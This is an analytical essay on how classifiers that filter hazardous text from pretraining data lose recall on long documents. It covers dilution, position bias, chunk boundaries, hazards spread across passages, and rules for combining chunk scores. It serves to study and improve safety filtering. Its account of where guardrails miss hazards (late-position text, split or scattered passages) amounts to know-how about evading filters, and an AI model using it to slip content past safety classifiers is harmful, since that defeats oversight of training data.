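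The results also look worse than they would for a filter that removes whole documents, because such a filter needs to find only one hazardous sentence in each. If a model finds half of all harmful sentences and its misses are independent, it will find at least one of ten 99.9% of the time. Real misses are probably not independent, since whatever makes a model miss one sentence is likely to make it miss the neighbouring ones.

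Ghorbanpour and Fraser joined sentences at random, which let them change one factor at a time, but the resulting text doesn't read like a document. An insult among unrelated sentences may be easier to spot than a hazardous method in a report whose other pages use the same vocabulary. The models detected explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse, and a technical hazard may contain no alarming words. The models were small, and newer ones are much more capable. The same patterns appeared in the revised version, which uses Llama 3.1 and covers harmful shares down to 1% and inputs up to 30,000 tokens.

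### Where the passage is

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested the effect of position with 1,500-token prompts in which a quarter of the text was harmful. They put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the prompt. Recall was generally highest for the first third and lowest for the last, although Mistral did slightly better on the middle third in two of the datasets.

Chen, Wu and Hu placed harmful text at five positions and compared recall at the two ends with recall at the three positions between them. For prompts, average recall was higher at the ends by 6.7 points in 256-word inputs and by 30.9 points in 16,384-word inputs. For responses, the gap grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points, and recall was highest at the very beginning at every length. They attribute the difference between prompts and responses to chat formatting, because guardrails check both ends of a user's message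 for instructions but mainly check the start of a response for warning signs.

Pretraining filters more often use encoders. Research on encoders has mostly measured embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts for search. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared the embedding of a full text with embeddings of its parts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, similarity to the full text was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. On another dataset, the figures were 0.90, 0.74 and 0.78.

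Those numbers alone don't prove a bias, because the opening of an article often summarizes the rest and should resemble the whole. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) used regression to separate the models' behaviour from writing habits. Across eight models, a sentence's influence still declined with its distance from the beginning, regardless of how the model represented position.

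*Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) found the same bias in texts made of several unrelated segments, like a newspaper page. It also found that attention was concentrated near the beginning. Spreading attention more evenly substantially reduced the bias and required no retraining.

Training is a likely cause of the underweighting. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists explanations from earlier research, including training texts that put the main point first and pipelines that truncate training inputs. A model trained on truncated inputs never sees the later parts of long documents. If training is the main cause, including hazardous passages at varied positions in the training data should help.

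An embedding's similarity to parts of its text isn't a hazard score. A classifier trained on a biased embedding might partly correct for the bias, but it can't recover detail that the embedding has lost. In the sample report, the passage begins at the 2,425th token of its chunk, about 30% of the way through. The rest of the chunk dilutes it, and it gets no benefit from being near either end.

### A classifier trained on whole web pages

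Mendu and colleagues built the HarmFormer filter because they considered existing moderation tools too focused on sentences to handle web pages. The filter is a Longformer with 149 million parameters that reads up to 1,024 tokens. For each of five kinds of harm, it labels a page as safe, topical (such as a news report about violence) or toxic.

GPT-4o labeled 3 million pages from three web corpora to provide training data for HarmFormer. Of these, 258,000 were selected, with many safe pages discarded to balance the set, and about nine tenths of the selected pages were used for training. On held-out pages, HarmFormer had an F1 of 0.85 overall, ranging from 0.91 for sexual content to 0.51 for hate and violence, where many errors involved pages that merely reported an incident. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, whose labels had an F1 of 0.83 against human experts on 491 pages.

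HateBERT, a model trained on abusive social media posts, had a recall of 29% on the same held-out pages. Further training on Mendu and colleagues' data raised its recall to 78% with the same 512-token window. Doubling Longformer's window added two points. Suitable training examples therefore mattered much more than window length. However, HateBERT was also learning new kinds of harm, so not all of its gain came from training on whole pages.

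The comparison with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, has little to do with dilution, because Mendu and colleagues split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score. Perspective still found only 51% of the toxic pages, against 79% for the GPT-4o prompt, which they attribute to its training on a narrower range of harms. They compared HarmFormer with Perspective only on short texts, where HarmFormer's recall was 84% and Perspective's was 55%. They don't break down the results by page length or by the position of the harmful text, so HarmFormer's sensitivity to dilution remains unknown.

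### Whether larger windows solve the problem

A larger window does help with text that a truncating filter would never read, since even a low chance of detection is better than none. Some models also handle long text well. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which has 20 billion parameters, lost only five points of recall between 256 and 16,384 words. None of the models Chen, Wu and Hu tested was larger, and the best current models may lose less. But they would be expensive to run on a whole corpus, since even GPT-OSS-SafeGuard has more than 100 times as many parameters as HarmFormer.

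Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found that irrelevant context can change a model's individual answers while barely affecting its overall accuracy. In a filter, corrected false alarms could offset new misses, so more hazardous documents would get through even though accuracy stayed the same.

Length can also hurt performance without dilution. Chroma, a database company, tested 18 language models on inputs of increasing length while keeping the tasks equally difficult, and found that performance still varied with length. *The First Drop of Ink*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference, found that removing misleading documents from a long input helped mainly because it made the input shorter.

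The main objection to a larger window in a pretraining filter is that it reduces the hazardous passage's share of what the classifier reads. Expanding the window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens cuts that share in the sample report from 29.3% to 7.3%. A smaller window increases the share. When Chen, Wu and Hu split inputs of 32,768 words into 256-word chunks and flagged an input if any chunk was unsafe, the average F1 of six guardrails rose from 40 to 78 without retraining. On inputs that were only 256 words long, the same procedure lowered F1 by one point.

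## Chunk boundaries and hazards spread over several passages

Small chunks reduce dilution but create more boundaries, any of which can split a hazardous passage. The classifier then scores the two fragments separately, and either may look less hazardous than the whole. Other hazards are spread over passages many pages apart or in different documents, so moving the boundaries doesn't help.

### Ways to cut a document

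The simplest method starts a new chunk after a fixed number of tokens, even mid-sentence. In *An Exploration of Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Efficient Long Document Classification*, Chalkidis, Dai and colleagues (2022) call this greedy segmentation and compare it with two alternatives. Sentence-wise segmentation gives every sentence its own chunk. Dynamic segmentation, which they chose for their models, adds whole sentences to a chunk until the next one would not fit.

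Chalkidis and colleagues compare the three cutting methods by argument and a worked diagram, without measured scores. Their models read a fixed number of 128-token chunks and fill unused space with blank tokens, so the cutting method determines how much of a document fits. On the sample report, with its 25-token sentences, a model with 32 chunks would read about the first 4,096 tokens with greedy cutting, 4,000 with dynamic cutting and only 800 with sentence-wise cutting. Greedy cutting wastes the least space, but they warn that splitting sentences arbitrarily could be catastrophic in the occasional case where context is especially important.

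A hazard filter that scores chunks one at a time can use as many chunks as it needs, so blank space in a chunk wastes computing time but doesn't cause any text to be left out. Dynamic cutting therefore suits this kind of filter well, although it can still split a 24-sentence passage between two chunks.

Overlapping chunks deal with that more directly by repeating the end of each chunk at the start of the next. *Hierarchical Transformers for Long Document Classification* (2019) used overlapping segments of fixed size and a second, smaller model to combine them. Dai and colleagues' classifiers improved when the first quarter of each chunk repeated the end of the previous one.

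Filters can also cut documents at paragraph breaks or headings, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Dai and colleagues found that cutting at paragraphs did not help on human rights cases, and on hospital discharge summaries it did substantially worse than cutting into equal lengths. However, they truncated or padded all paragraphs to the same length, so long paragraphs lost their ends. A filter could split long paragraphs instead.

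Chalkidis and colleagues got a better result on a task that labels each paragraph of a court judgment by type of argument. Their model, which treats each paragraph as a separate chunk, was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a Longformer with an attention window of the same size. A Longformer with a window four times as wide reached 80.4%. The gain may come mostly from letting the model read each paragraph as a whole, which a wider window also does.

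### How often a boundary cuts a passage

Suppose a filter cuts every w tokens without overlap, and a passage of m tokens (no more than w) is equally likely to begin anywhere. The passage has m − 1 gaps between its tokens, and a boundary in any of them cuts it. Boundaries are w tokens apart, so there are w equally likely alignments, and m − 1 of them put a boundary inside the passage:

P(cut) = (m − 1) / w

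This is almost the same as m / w, the passage's share of a chunk that holds all of it. Halving the chunk size doubles that share, but it also doubles the chance of a cut. A cut does limited damage because the larger fragment always has at least half of the passage, and three quarters on average.

When chunks of w tokens overlap by o tokens, a new chunk starts every w − o tokens. A passage can begin at most w − o − 1 tokens after the latest chunk start, which leaves at least o + 1 tokens before that chunk ends. Any passage of up to o + 1 tokens therefore appears in full in at least one chunk. For a longer passage of m tokens, where m ≤ w, the chance that no chunk contains it whole is (m − o − 1) / (w − o). Each chunk adds only w − o new tokens, so the filter has to process w / (w − o) times as much text.

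The sample report's hazardous passage stays whole in chunks of 8,192 tokens, but with chunks of 512, a boundary after token 27,136 splits it.

| Chunk size | Chunks in the report | Chance of cutting a random 600-token passage | Where the passage falls in the sample report | Compute needed to guarantee a whole passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 5 | 7.3% | Whole, in the 4th | 1.08 times |
| 2,048 | 20 | 29.2% | Whole, in the 14th | 1.41 times |
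| 1,024 | 40 | 58.5% | Whole, in the 27th | 2.41 times |
| 512 | 79 | 100% | 136 tokens in the 53rd, 464 in the 54th | Impossible |

With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the passage happens to fall within one chunk. A partial overlap is often a good compromise. If chunks of 2,048 tokens overlap by a quarter, the filter processes a third more tokens, and the chance that no chunk contains the whole passage falls from 29.2% to 5.7%.

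### What a fragment loses

The simple averaging classifier used earlier to illustrate dilution detects the passage better in small chunks, even when they split it. The 464-token fragment fills 91% of its chunk, which scores 0.96, while the 8,192-token chunk containing the whole passage scores 0.03.

That calculation assumes that a token contributes the same amount whatever surrounds it, but in real text, later sentences often depend on earlier ones. Suppose, as a harmless example, that a filter looks for doses of one particular medicine. The first 136 tokens of a passage name the medicine and describe the patients, and the next 464 say how much of "the drug" to give and when. If the passage is split between these two parts, the first fragment has no dose, and the second could be about almost any medicine. Researchers call this context fragmentation, and *Length-Aware Multi-Kernel Transformer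 for Long Document Classification* (2024) treats it as one of two inherent problems of long-document models.

The best chunk size depends on what the classifier is looking for. Dai and colleagues found that short chunks worked well for assigning codes to hospital summaries, with performance beginning to fall above 128 tokens. Human rights cases benefited from longer chunks, and newsgroup posts did best at 256 tokens. This may be because a short remark can justify a diagnosis code, while recognizing a rights violation requires reading about a sequence of events. Their models also combined information from all the chunks in a second stage, so a filter that scores each chunk separately would probably need longer chunks. Such a filter could also score every document at two chunk sizes, using roughly twice the compute.

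### Joint hazards

A joint hazard arises only when someone reads several individually harmless passages together. Let h(X) be the amount by which a text X helps its reader toward a dangerous capability. Passages A and B have a joint hazard if:

h(A and B) > max(h(A), h(B))

A filter has a problem when h(A) and h(B) are both at or below its threshold and h(A and B) is above it.

Suppose h(A) is 0.2, h(B) is 0.3, h(A and B) is 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. Even a perfect classifier, whose scores equal h, gives 0.2 to the chunk with A and 0.3 to the chunk with B. A rule that takes the highest chunk score gives the document 0.3 and keeps it. To catch it, the developer would have to lower the threshold below 0.3, and the filter would then remove every document that contains B, with or without A. This holds for any values of h, because the highest score exceeds the threshold whenever one chunk's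 score does, while a joint hazard requires both passages. Adding the scores doesn't work either, because a document with A and B would get 0.5, while one that contains B twice would get 0.6.

A cut can split an ordinary hazardous passage into two fragments that are harmless separately. Overlap fixes that because the fragments are adjacent, but it can't help when the parts are far apart. For example, a filter that should remove doses of named medicines might process a hospital handbook of the same length as the sample report. Around token 3,000, the handbook says that patients on a certain medicine follow "schedule 4 in Appendix C". Around token 36,000, Appendix C lists amounts and times under "schedule 4" without naming any medicine. With chunks of 8,192 tokens, the first part is in chunk 1 and the second in chunk 5. Neither chunk gives a dose of a named medicine, so a classifier would be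 right to score both low. Only a chunk of more than 33,000 tokens could contain both parts.

If the hospital publishes Appendix C as a separate file, as journals often do with supplements, even a classifier that reads whole documents will miss the connection. Scoring every pair of documents is impractical because the 410 million documents in the main corpus of *Deep Ignorance* make about 84 quadrillion pairs, which is far too many. A developer could instead search for documents that share an unusual label, but many hospitals might use the label "schedule 4".

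To test a filter for this weakness, a developer needs examples in which the hazard depends on several passages together. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a check that developers could adapt. Each of its training questions depends on two to five pieces of evidence in a text of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. A separate model measures how useful each piece is, and the procedure discards a question if one piece alone provides most of the value of the full set.

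### Classification by compilation

Governments have faced the same problem with state secrets. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the current US rules on classified information. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That association must meet the standards for classification, and the separate items must not reveal it. These two conditions closely match the definition of a joint hazard that a filter would miss. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the order, applies it to the use of classified information in AI systems.

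The main criticism predates this order. Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, wrote *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) for the Department of Energy. Quist argues that unclassified items should stay unclassified when someone merely gathers them together. An adversary can collect the same items independently, so classifying the collection protects little and makes the classification system less credible. If a collection does reveal a secret, officials should have classified at least one of the pieces. Quist calls this the keystone principle and compares it to withholding a key piece of a jigsaw puzzle so that no one can assemble the picture.

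Quist also argues that because each unclassified item causes zero damage, any number of them together cause zero damage. This is the weakest part of the case, because it assumes that damage adds up item by item, which isn't true of a joint hazard. Quist concedes much of this point elsewhere by accepting that officials may classify information because of its association with other information.

The courts have been inconsistent. In a 1982 case that Quist describes, a reporter asked the US Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 major combat units. Under Army rules, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release the full list, reasoning that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed, partly because it accepted that the full list was more sensitive than its parts. By then the Army had changed its rules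 to classify each unit's ratings, as the keystone principle recommends.

Another of Quist's observations applies almost directly to chunk scoring. The Defense Department marked the classification of every paragraph in a document. The Energy Department did not do this for its nuclear secrets, partly because a paragraph's classification can depend on the other paragraphs. Quist suspects that the Defense Department relied on the compilation rule to correct errors from judging paragraphs in isolation.

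Commenting on Navy instructions from 2008, the Federation of American Scientists called classification by compilation a disputed policy that lends itself to misuse because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification. The Navy had told its classifiers to consider compilation because of the large volume of data on its networks and websites. A pretraining corpus is far larger, and a filter that removed every passage that might be dangerous in some combination would remove much ordinary science. The executive order guards against overuse by directing officials not to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, whereas filters with low thresholds remove doubtful text.

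The keystone principle is more practical for filters because the filter has to remove only one part. In the hospital example, removing the page with schedule 4 would be enough. This works when one part is rare and has little other use, but not when thousands of textbooks contain every part or when schedule 4 also covers a dozen medicines that the developer wants the model to know about.

Intelligence analysts use the term "mosaic theory" for the idea that harmless details can be combined into something significant. Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that this is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument. The argument for filtering harmless-looking passages out of pretraining data depends on whether a language model can put them together.

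### Whether models combine scattered facts

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact after every explicit statement of it had been removed from the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements of the distances and directions between known cities and five places given only code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from these places, and no single statement identified a place.

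When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred, putting a 57% probability on the correct option when given a choice between local foods and foods from neighbouring countries. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. In another task, models learned the bias of a coin from individual flips, which required combining well over 100 training examples.

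GPT-3.5 essentially failed the city task when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of being trained on them. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably inferred the cities during training. If so, a classifier that read a batch of such documents together could still miss what a model would learn from them. But the prompts had far fewer statements than the training set, and GPT-4 did better in preliminary tests with prompts.

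The experiments also favoured the models because each place had 5,045 statements about it and the training set contained nothing else. Results varied between runs and were poor for more complex structures. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the much harder inferences that would matter for safety.

The hospital example has a different structure, with two facts that each appear perhaps once and share a label. Researchers call this a two-hop problem. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested it with questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They used a chain of facts only if the model could answer a question about each fact separately, and they turned off written reasoning. The table gives results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models:

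| Facts to combine | All facts in the prompt, under invented names | All facts from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | at least 94% | not given |
| 4 or more | falls steeply, to 29% or less at 6 | 12% or less |

Smaller models can struggle even when all the facts are in one short passage. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and a question into seven short sentences. Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. The best models, transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

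According to earlier research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), one reason may be that a model often retrieves the linking fact correctly but then fails to use it in its later layers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also cites findings that models struggle to chain several statements from their training data, although larger models are better at reasoning from statements in that data.

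These results somewhat reassure filter developers, but they exclude written reasoning. A model that writes down both facts has them in its context, and the models that Detkov and colleagues tested combined two facts every time when both were in context. A model that reasons in writing can therefore probably combine facts from separate training documents, provided that it has learned both and recalls the right ones. Models' weakness at combining recalled facts without writing them down is not a reliable safeguard against hazards spread over several passages.

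### What summaries and whole-document reading recover

A classifier with a window of 40,000 tokens could read both parts of the hospital handbook at once, but it would still have to overcome dilution and connect them. *When Thoughts Meet Facts* (2025) notes that giving long-context models more documents doesn't necessarily improve their reasoning, and that these models often lack explicit strategies for combining evidence. The connection is easier to make once the relevant text has been found. In *NovelHopQA* (2025), seven language models all averaged above 90% on one- to four-step questions about novels when they received only the excerpts the questions came from.

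Hierarchical models can process a whole document with less computation by turning each chunk into a vector and then passing information between the vectors. Chalkidis and colleagues compared two versions. The first exchanged information between chunks at several stages and was pretrained to do so. The second had untrained layers added at the end for this exchange. On hospital summaries, where one remark can justify a label, the first scored 78.9 and the second 78.8. On multiple-choice questions about long texts, the first scored 39.2 and the second 25.1, where guessing among the four answers would give about 25. Exchanging information between chunks seems to help mainly when the answer depends on several parts of the text, and only if the model has learned to do it. Even the better score was low. The texts averaged 6,821 tokens, more than the models' limit of 4,096, and the models had only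 about 150 million parameters, a typical size for a filter.

In a hierarchical model, the vector for chunk 1 of the handbook would have to record that the medicine uses schedule 4, and the vector for chunk 5 would have to record the amounts under that label. A vector that mainly represents a chunk's general subject would lose both details. *ChuLo* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives key phrases more weight when compressing each chunk into a vector, to preserve important content. On Park and colleagues' EU laws with the key sections moved to the end, it had an F1 of 72.4, compared with 70.5 for truncated BERT. However, it picks phrases that are important to the whole document, and a single hazardous page in an eighty-page document may not contain any of them.

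Written summaries have similar strengths and weaknesses. If a language model summarizes each of the sample report's 79 small chunks in 100 tokens, the summaries come to 7,900 tokens and fit in one 8,192-token window. A classifier could then detect that a document covers two subjects that are worrying together. It would miss a joint hazard that depends on a number or a cross-reference, because summaries tend to leave out such details.

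Summaries are probably more useful for restoring context to a fragment. A filter can put a short summary of the document, or just its title and section headings, in front of each chunk. In the earlier example, this could help the classifier identify which medicine "the drug" refers to. A 100-token summary leaves 412 tokens for text in a 512-token window, so the filter needs about 24% more chunks. The summary also dilutes the chunk slightly, and if it mentions a dangerous subject, it may raise the scores of harmless chunks throughout the document.

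None of these methods can detect a hazard that arises only from combining separate documents, unless another step first groups those documents. A developer who already knows of such a combination can search the corpus for its rarest part and remove it.

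## Turning passage scores into a keep-or-drop verdict

A filter that scores chunks separately needs an aggregation rule to turn the scores into one verdict. Split into 512-token chunks, the sample report gets 79 scores. Suppose the classifier gives 0.95 to the chunk with most of the hazardous passage and 0.02 to each of the other 78. Depending on the rule, the report's overall score could be as low as 0.03 or as high as 0.99.

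### The rules and what each one assumes

In the table, a document has n chunks with scores s₁ to sₙ, and chunk i is lᵢ tokens long.

| Rule | Document score | A document counts as hazardous if |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | highest sᵢ | any one chunk is hazardous |
| Mean | Σsᵢ / n | its average chunk is hazardous |
| Length-weighted mean | Σlᵢsᵢ / Σlᵢ | its average token is in hazardous text |
| Top-k mean | mean of the k highest scores | its k worst chunks are hazardous on average |
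| Noisy-OR | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ) | at least one chunk is probably hazardous |
| Count | number of chunks or listed terms that the filter flags | it has enough hazardous items |
| Density | count / document length | hazardous items are frequent in it |
| Learned attention | Σaᵢsᵢ, with weights aᵢ from a trained network | the chunks with the most weight are hazardous |

A filter that drops a document if any chunk's score exceeds the threshold uses the maximum rule. The top-k mean equals the maximum when k is 1 and the mean when k is n, the number of chunks. Noisy-OR treats each score as the probability that its chunk is hazardous and computes the probability that at least one chunk is, assuming the chunks are independent.

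Weighting by length matters mostly for short documents. A 576-token document splits into one chunk of 512 tokens and one of 64. A plain mean gives the 64-token chunk half the weight, while a length-weighted mean gives it 11%.

The next table applies the rules to the sample report and three other invented documents. The first is a short paper of five chunks, one of which scores 0.95. The second is a harmless history book of 79 chunks that each score 0.02. The third is a harmless microbiology manual, also of 79 chunks, that each score 0.10 because the manual's vocabulary is slightly suspicious.

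| Rule | Short hazardous paper | Sample report | Harmless history | Harmless microbiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.21 | 0.032 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Top-3 mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mean of top 20% | 0.95 | 0.078 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.95 | 0.990 | 0.80 | 0.9998 |
| Count of chunks above 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Density of chunks above 0.5 | 20% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

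Three of the rules (the mean, the mean of the top 20% and noisy-OR) score the harmless microbiology manual higher than the sample report, so any threshold that catches the report also removes the manual. Density scores the report only slightly higher than the manual. A harmless 20-chunk document with one mistakenly flagged chunk would have a density of 5%, almost four times the report's.

### False alarms in long documents

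*Extreme Learning Machines for Attention-based Multiple Instance Learning in Whole-Slide Image Classification* (2025), a paper on tissue images, sets a useful standard for aggregation rules. A rule should respond as strongly as possible to a single positive part and as little as possible to the number of parts. These aims conflict, since the mean is little affected by the number of parts but responds weakly to a single positive one, while the maximum responds strongly to both.

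Under the maximum rule, every extra chunk is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a share p of benign chunks and its errors are independent. The filter keeps a benign document of n chunks only if the classifier passes all of them, so the chance of dropping it is:

P(drop) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5%, the filter drops 2.5% of benign documents with 5 chunks and 32.7% of those with 79.

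To hold the rate for documents at a chosen level α, a developer can solve that equation for p:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the Šidák correction. For small α it is about α/n, so a document with 79 chunks needs a per-chunk false-positive rate about 79 times lower than the rate for the whole document. Reaching that rate means raising the threshold, which reduces recall. The loss depends on how well the classifier separates hazardous chunks from benign ones. Suppose the raw scores of the two groups follow normal curves of equal width, and a threshold that flags 0.5% of benign chunks catches 95% of hazardous ones.

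| Chunks in the document | Benign documents dropped at 0.5% per chunk | Rate per chunk that holds documents at 0.5% | Recall for one hazardous chunk at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.10% | 87% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.025% | 77% |
| 79 | 32.7% | 0.0063% | 65% |

With the correction, the filter misses about a third of hazardous passages in documents as long as the sample report, compared with one in twenty in documents of a single chunk. It is less likely to miss a document entirely when the document has several hazardous passages. If there are three and the misses are independent, the filter catches at least one of them 96% of the time, even at 79 chunks.

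Dilution makes a hazardous chunk stand out less when the chunk is large. The calculation behind the table leaves out this effect, so the table seems to favour large chunks because the sample report needs only five chunks of 8,192 tokens. A developer therefore has to test chunk size and threshold together.

### When errors come in clusters

Real errors are not independent. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) found that an existing toxicity classifier gave high scores to inoffensive passages from the Bible, possibly because the archaic language was unlike its training data. A classifier with that fault will probably flag many chapters of the same old book and almost nothing in a modern one.

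Suppose that 1% of benign documents confuse the classifier, which flags half of their chunks at random and none in the others. The false-positive rate per chunk is still 0.5%, but the maximum rule now drops only about 1% of benign documents, whether they have 5 chunks or 79. With independent errors, it would drop 32.7% of the 79-chunk documents. A developer who applied the Šidák correction here would lose a lot of recall, even though the false-positive rate per document barely rises with length.

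Clustered errors also make the count rule less useful. If errors are independent, requiring two flagged chunks instead of one cuts the share of benign 79-chunk documents that the filter drops from 32.7% to 6.0%. In the clustered example, the share stays at 1% because each confusing document has dozens of flagged chunks. The dropped documents are also all of one kind, and if that kind is harmless virology, the model could miss most of what it would have learned about the subject.

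Misses can cluster too. Three hazardous passages in one report probably share an author and a vocabulary, so a classifier that misses the first is more likely to miss the others. The 96% figure is therefore too high.

Real errors fall somewhere between these extremes, so the false-positive rate per chunk is a poor predictor of the rate per document. Developers can measure the per-document rate directly by running whole benign documents of different lengths through the filter, then set a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

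### Why noisy-OR suits only short documents

Noisy-OR has a stronger length bias than the maximum, because it adds up small scores that mean nothing individually. If each chunk of a benign document scores 0.02, the document passes 0.5 once it has 35 chunks. In *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) describe a speech recognition model that gave one speech sound a probability of about 0.02 in each of 130 steps, which noisy-OR combined into 0.93.

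Neighbouring chunks tend to resemble one another, as neighbouring steps in a recording do, and overlap makes them more similar. If a doubtful paragraph appears in two overlapping chunks and gives each a score of 0.5, noisy-OR combines the scores into 0.75, even though both are based on the same paragraph.

*An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) describes software that selects papers for literature reviews. The software combines chunk scores with noisy-OR and can include only the highest-scoring chunks. With the top five chunks, the sample report gets 0.95, the microbiology manual 0.41 and the history book 0.10, so the order is now right. Some length bias remains, because the five highest scores out of 79 tend to be higher than the five highest out of ten.

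### Learning passage scores from document labels

Aggregation rules also matter when training the classifier, because labels usually describe whole documents, as the expert labels used by O'Brien and colleagues do. If a developer copied the sample report's label to all 79 of its chunks, nearly all would be mislabeled.

Multiple-instance learning trains on such labels without assuming that they apply to every part. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) named the problem and explained it with an example about key chains. Everyone in an office has a chain of keys, one of which opens the supply room. A locksmith sees the chains but isn't told which key works, and has to infer what shape opens the door.

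The practical problem was to predict which molecules smell of musk. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and only one or a few of them produce the smell. Algorithms that ignored this did very badly on the two sets of 92 and 102 molecules. The best algorithm tried to identify the responsible shapes, and it predicted correctly 89% of the time.

Researchers now call a whole a bag and its parts instances, so a document is a bag of chunks. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise. This definition matches the maximum rule, which gives a document the score of its highest-scoring chunk, but it doesn't cover hazards that arise only when chunks are combined.

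At each training step, the model scores every chunk, the aggregation rule combines the scores, and the training software adjusts the model to reduce the error between the combined score and the document's label. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) describes how the rule determines how much each instance (here, each chunk) contributes to that adjustment. With the maximum, the model learns only from the highest-scoring chunk in each document. With the mean, every chunk counts equally, so training on a hazardous document also pushes up the scores of its harmless chunks.

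Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, distinguish two designs. An instance-level model scores each chunk and combines the scores. An embedding-level model combines the chunks' vectors into one document vector and scores that. They call the mean a bad way to combine instance scores, though they allow that it can work for vectors. Their own rule is a weighted average of the vectors, in which a small network sets the weight of chunk k from its vector hₖ:

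aₖ = exp(w · tanh(Vhₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(w · tanh(Vhⱼ))

The network learns V and w during training. This method matched the best earlier ones on standard benchmarks and beat other methods on images of handwritten digits and on two sets of tissue images. The weights also indicate which parts led to a positive verdict, which would help someone reviewing a filter's decisions.

Attention over chunks can still dilute a single hazardous chunk, just as attention over tokens can dilute a passage. If the exponent in the attention formula is 3 higher for the hazardous chunk than for each of the others, that chunk gets 83% of the weight in a document of 5 chunks, but only 20% in one of 79.

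### What training experiments found

The clearest comparison of rules used in training comes from sound recognition, where labels have the same limitation. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, trained models on about 50,000 ten-second recordings. The labels listed the vehicle and warning sounds in each recording but not when they occurred. The models had to identify the sounds in new recordings and locate them to within a second.

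Two of the five rules average the passage scores, giving higher scores more weight. In the linear softmax, each score is its own weight, so the result is Σsᵢ² / Σsᵢ. The exponential softmax uses exp(sᵢ) as the weight, which favours high scores much less. On the sample report, the linear version gives 0.37 and the exponential version gives 0.05.

| Rule | F1 for whole recordings | Precision for one-second segments | Recall for one-second segments |
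|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3 | 49.0 | 27.7 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 |
| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.0 |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Attention | 49.2 | 36.8 | 44.2 |

The maximum did worst on whole recordings and missed the most segments, which is expected if the model learns from only one moment in each recording. The mean did best on whole recordings, but this may not carry over to documents, because a siren can last for much of a ten-second clip, while the hazardous passage is only 1.5% of the sample report. On a larger collection with two million training recordings, the five rules were nearly equal at identifying sounds, with average precision between 0.351 and 0.362.

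Attention had a less obvious fault. When a recording doesn't contain a sound, the model can lower the recording's score by moving weight away from high-scoring moments instead of lowering their scores. The verdict on the recording is then right, but the scores of those moments are still too high. A hazard filter with this fault might judge documents quite well but flag the wrong passages, which would matter to a developer who wanted to remove only the hazardous passages.

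Wang and colleagues got a similar result with noisy-OR. It was about as good as the maximum at naming the sounds in a recording, with an F1 score of 49.6 against 50.1. But in speech recognition, where the models were trained only on which speech sounds each utterance contained, the error rate was 91.5% with noisy-OR and 40.7% with the maximum. Under noisy-OR, many tiny scores can combine to match a positive label, so a model could fit the label without locating the sound.

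These results concern training. A developer can train with the linear softmax or attention, so that the model learns from more than one chunk per document, and then use the maximum chunk score when filtering.

### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* uses a count in its first stage and a maximum in its second. O'Brien and colleagues built the first stage, a blocklist, from 15,231 papers that the developers of a biosecurity benchmark had selected. The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in general text, then checked in a second pass that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. O'Brien and colleagues kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in the selected papers rather than in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, including some as ordinary as "bioinformatics".

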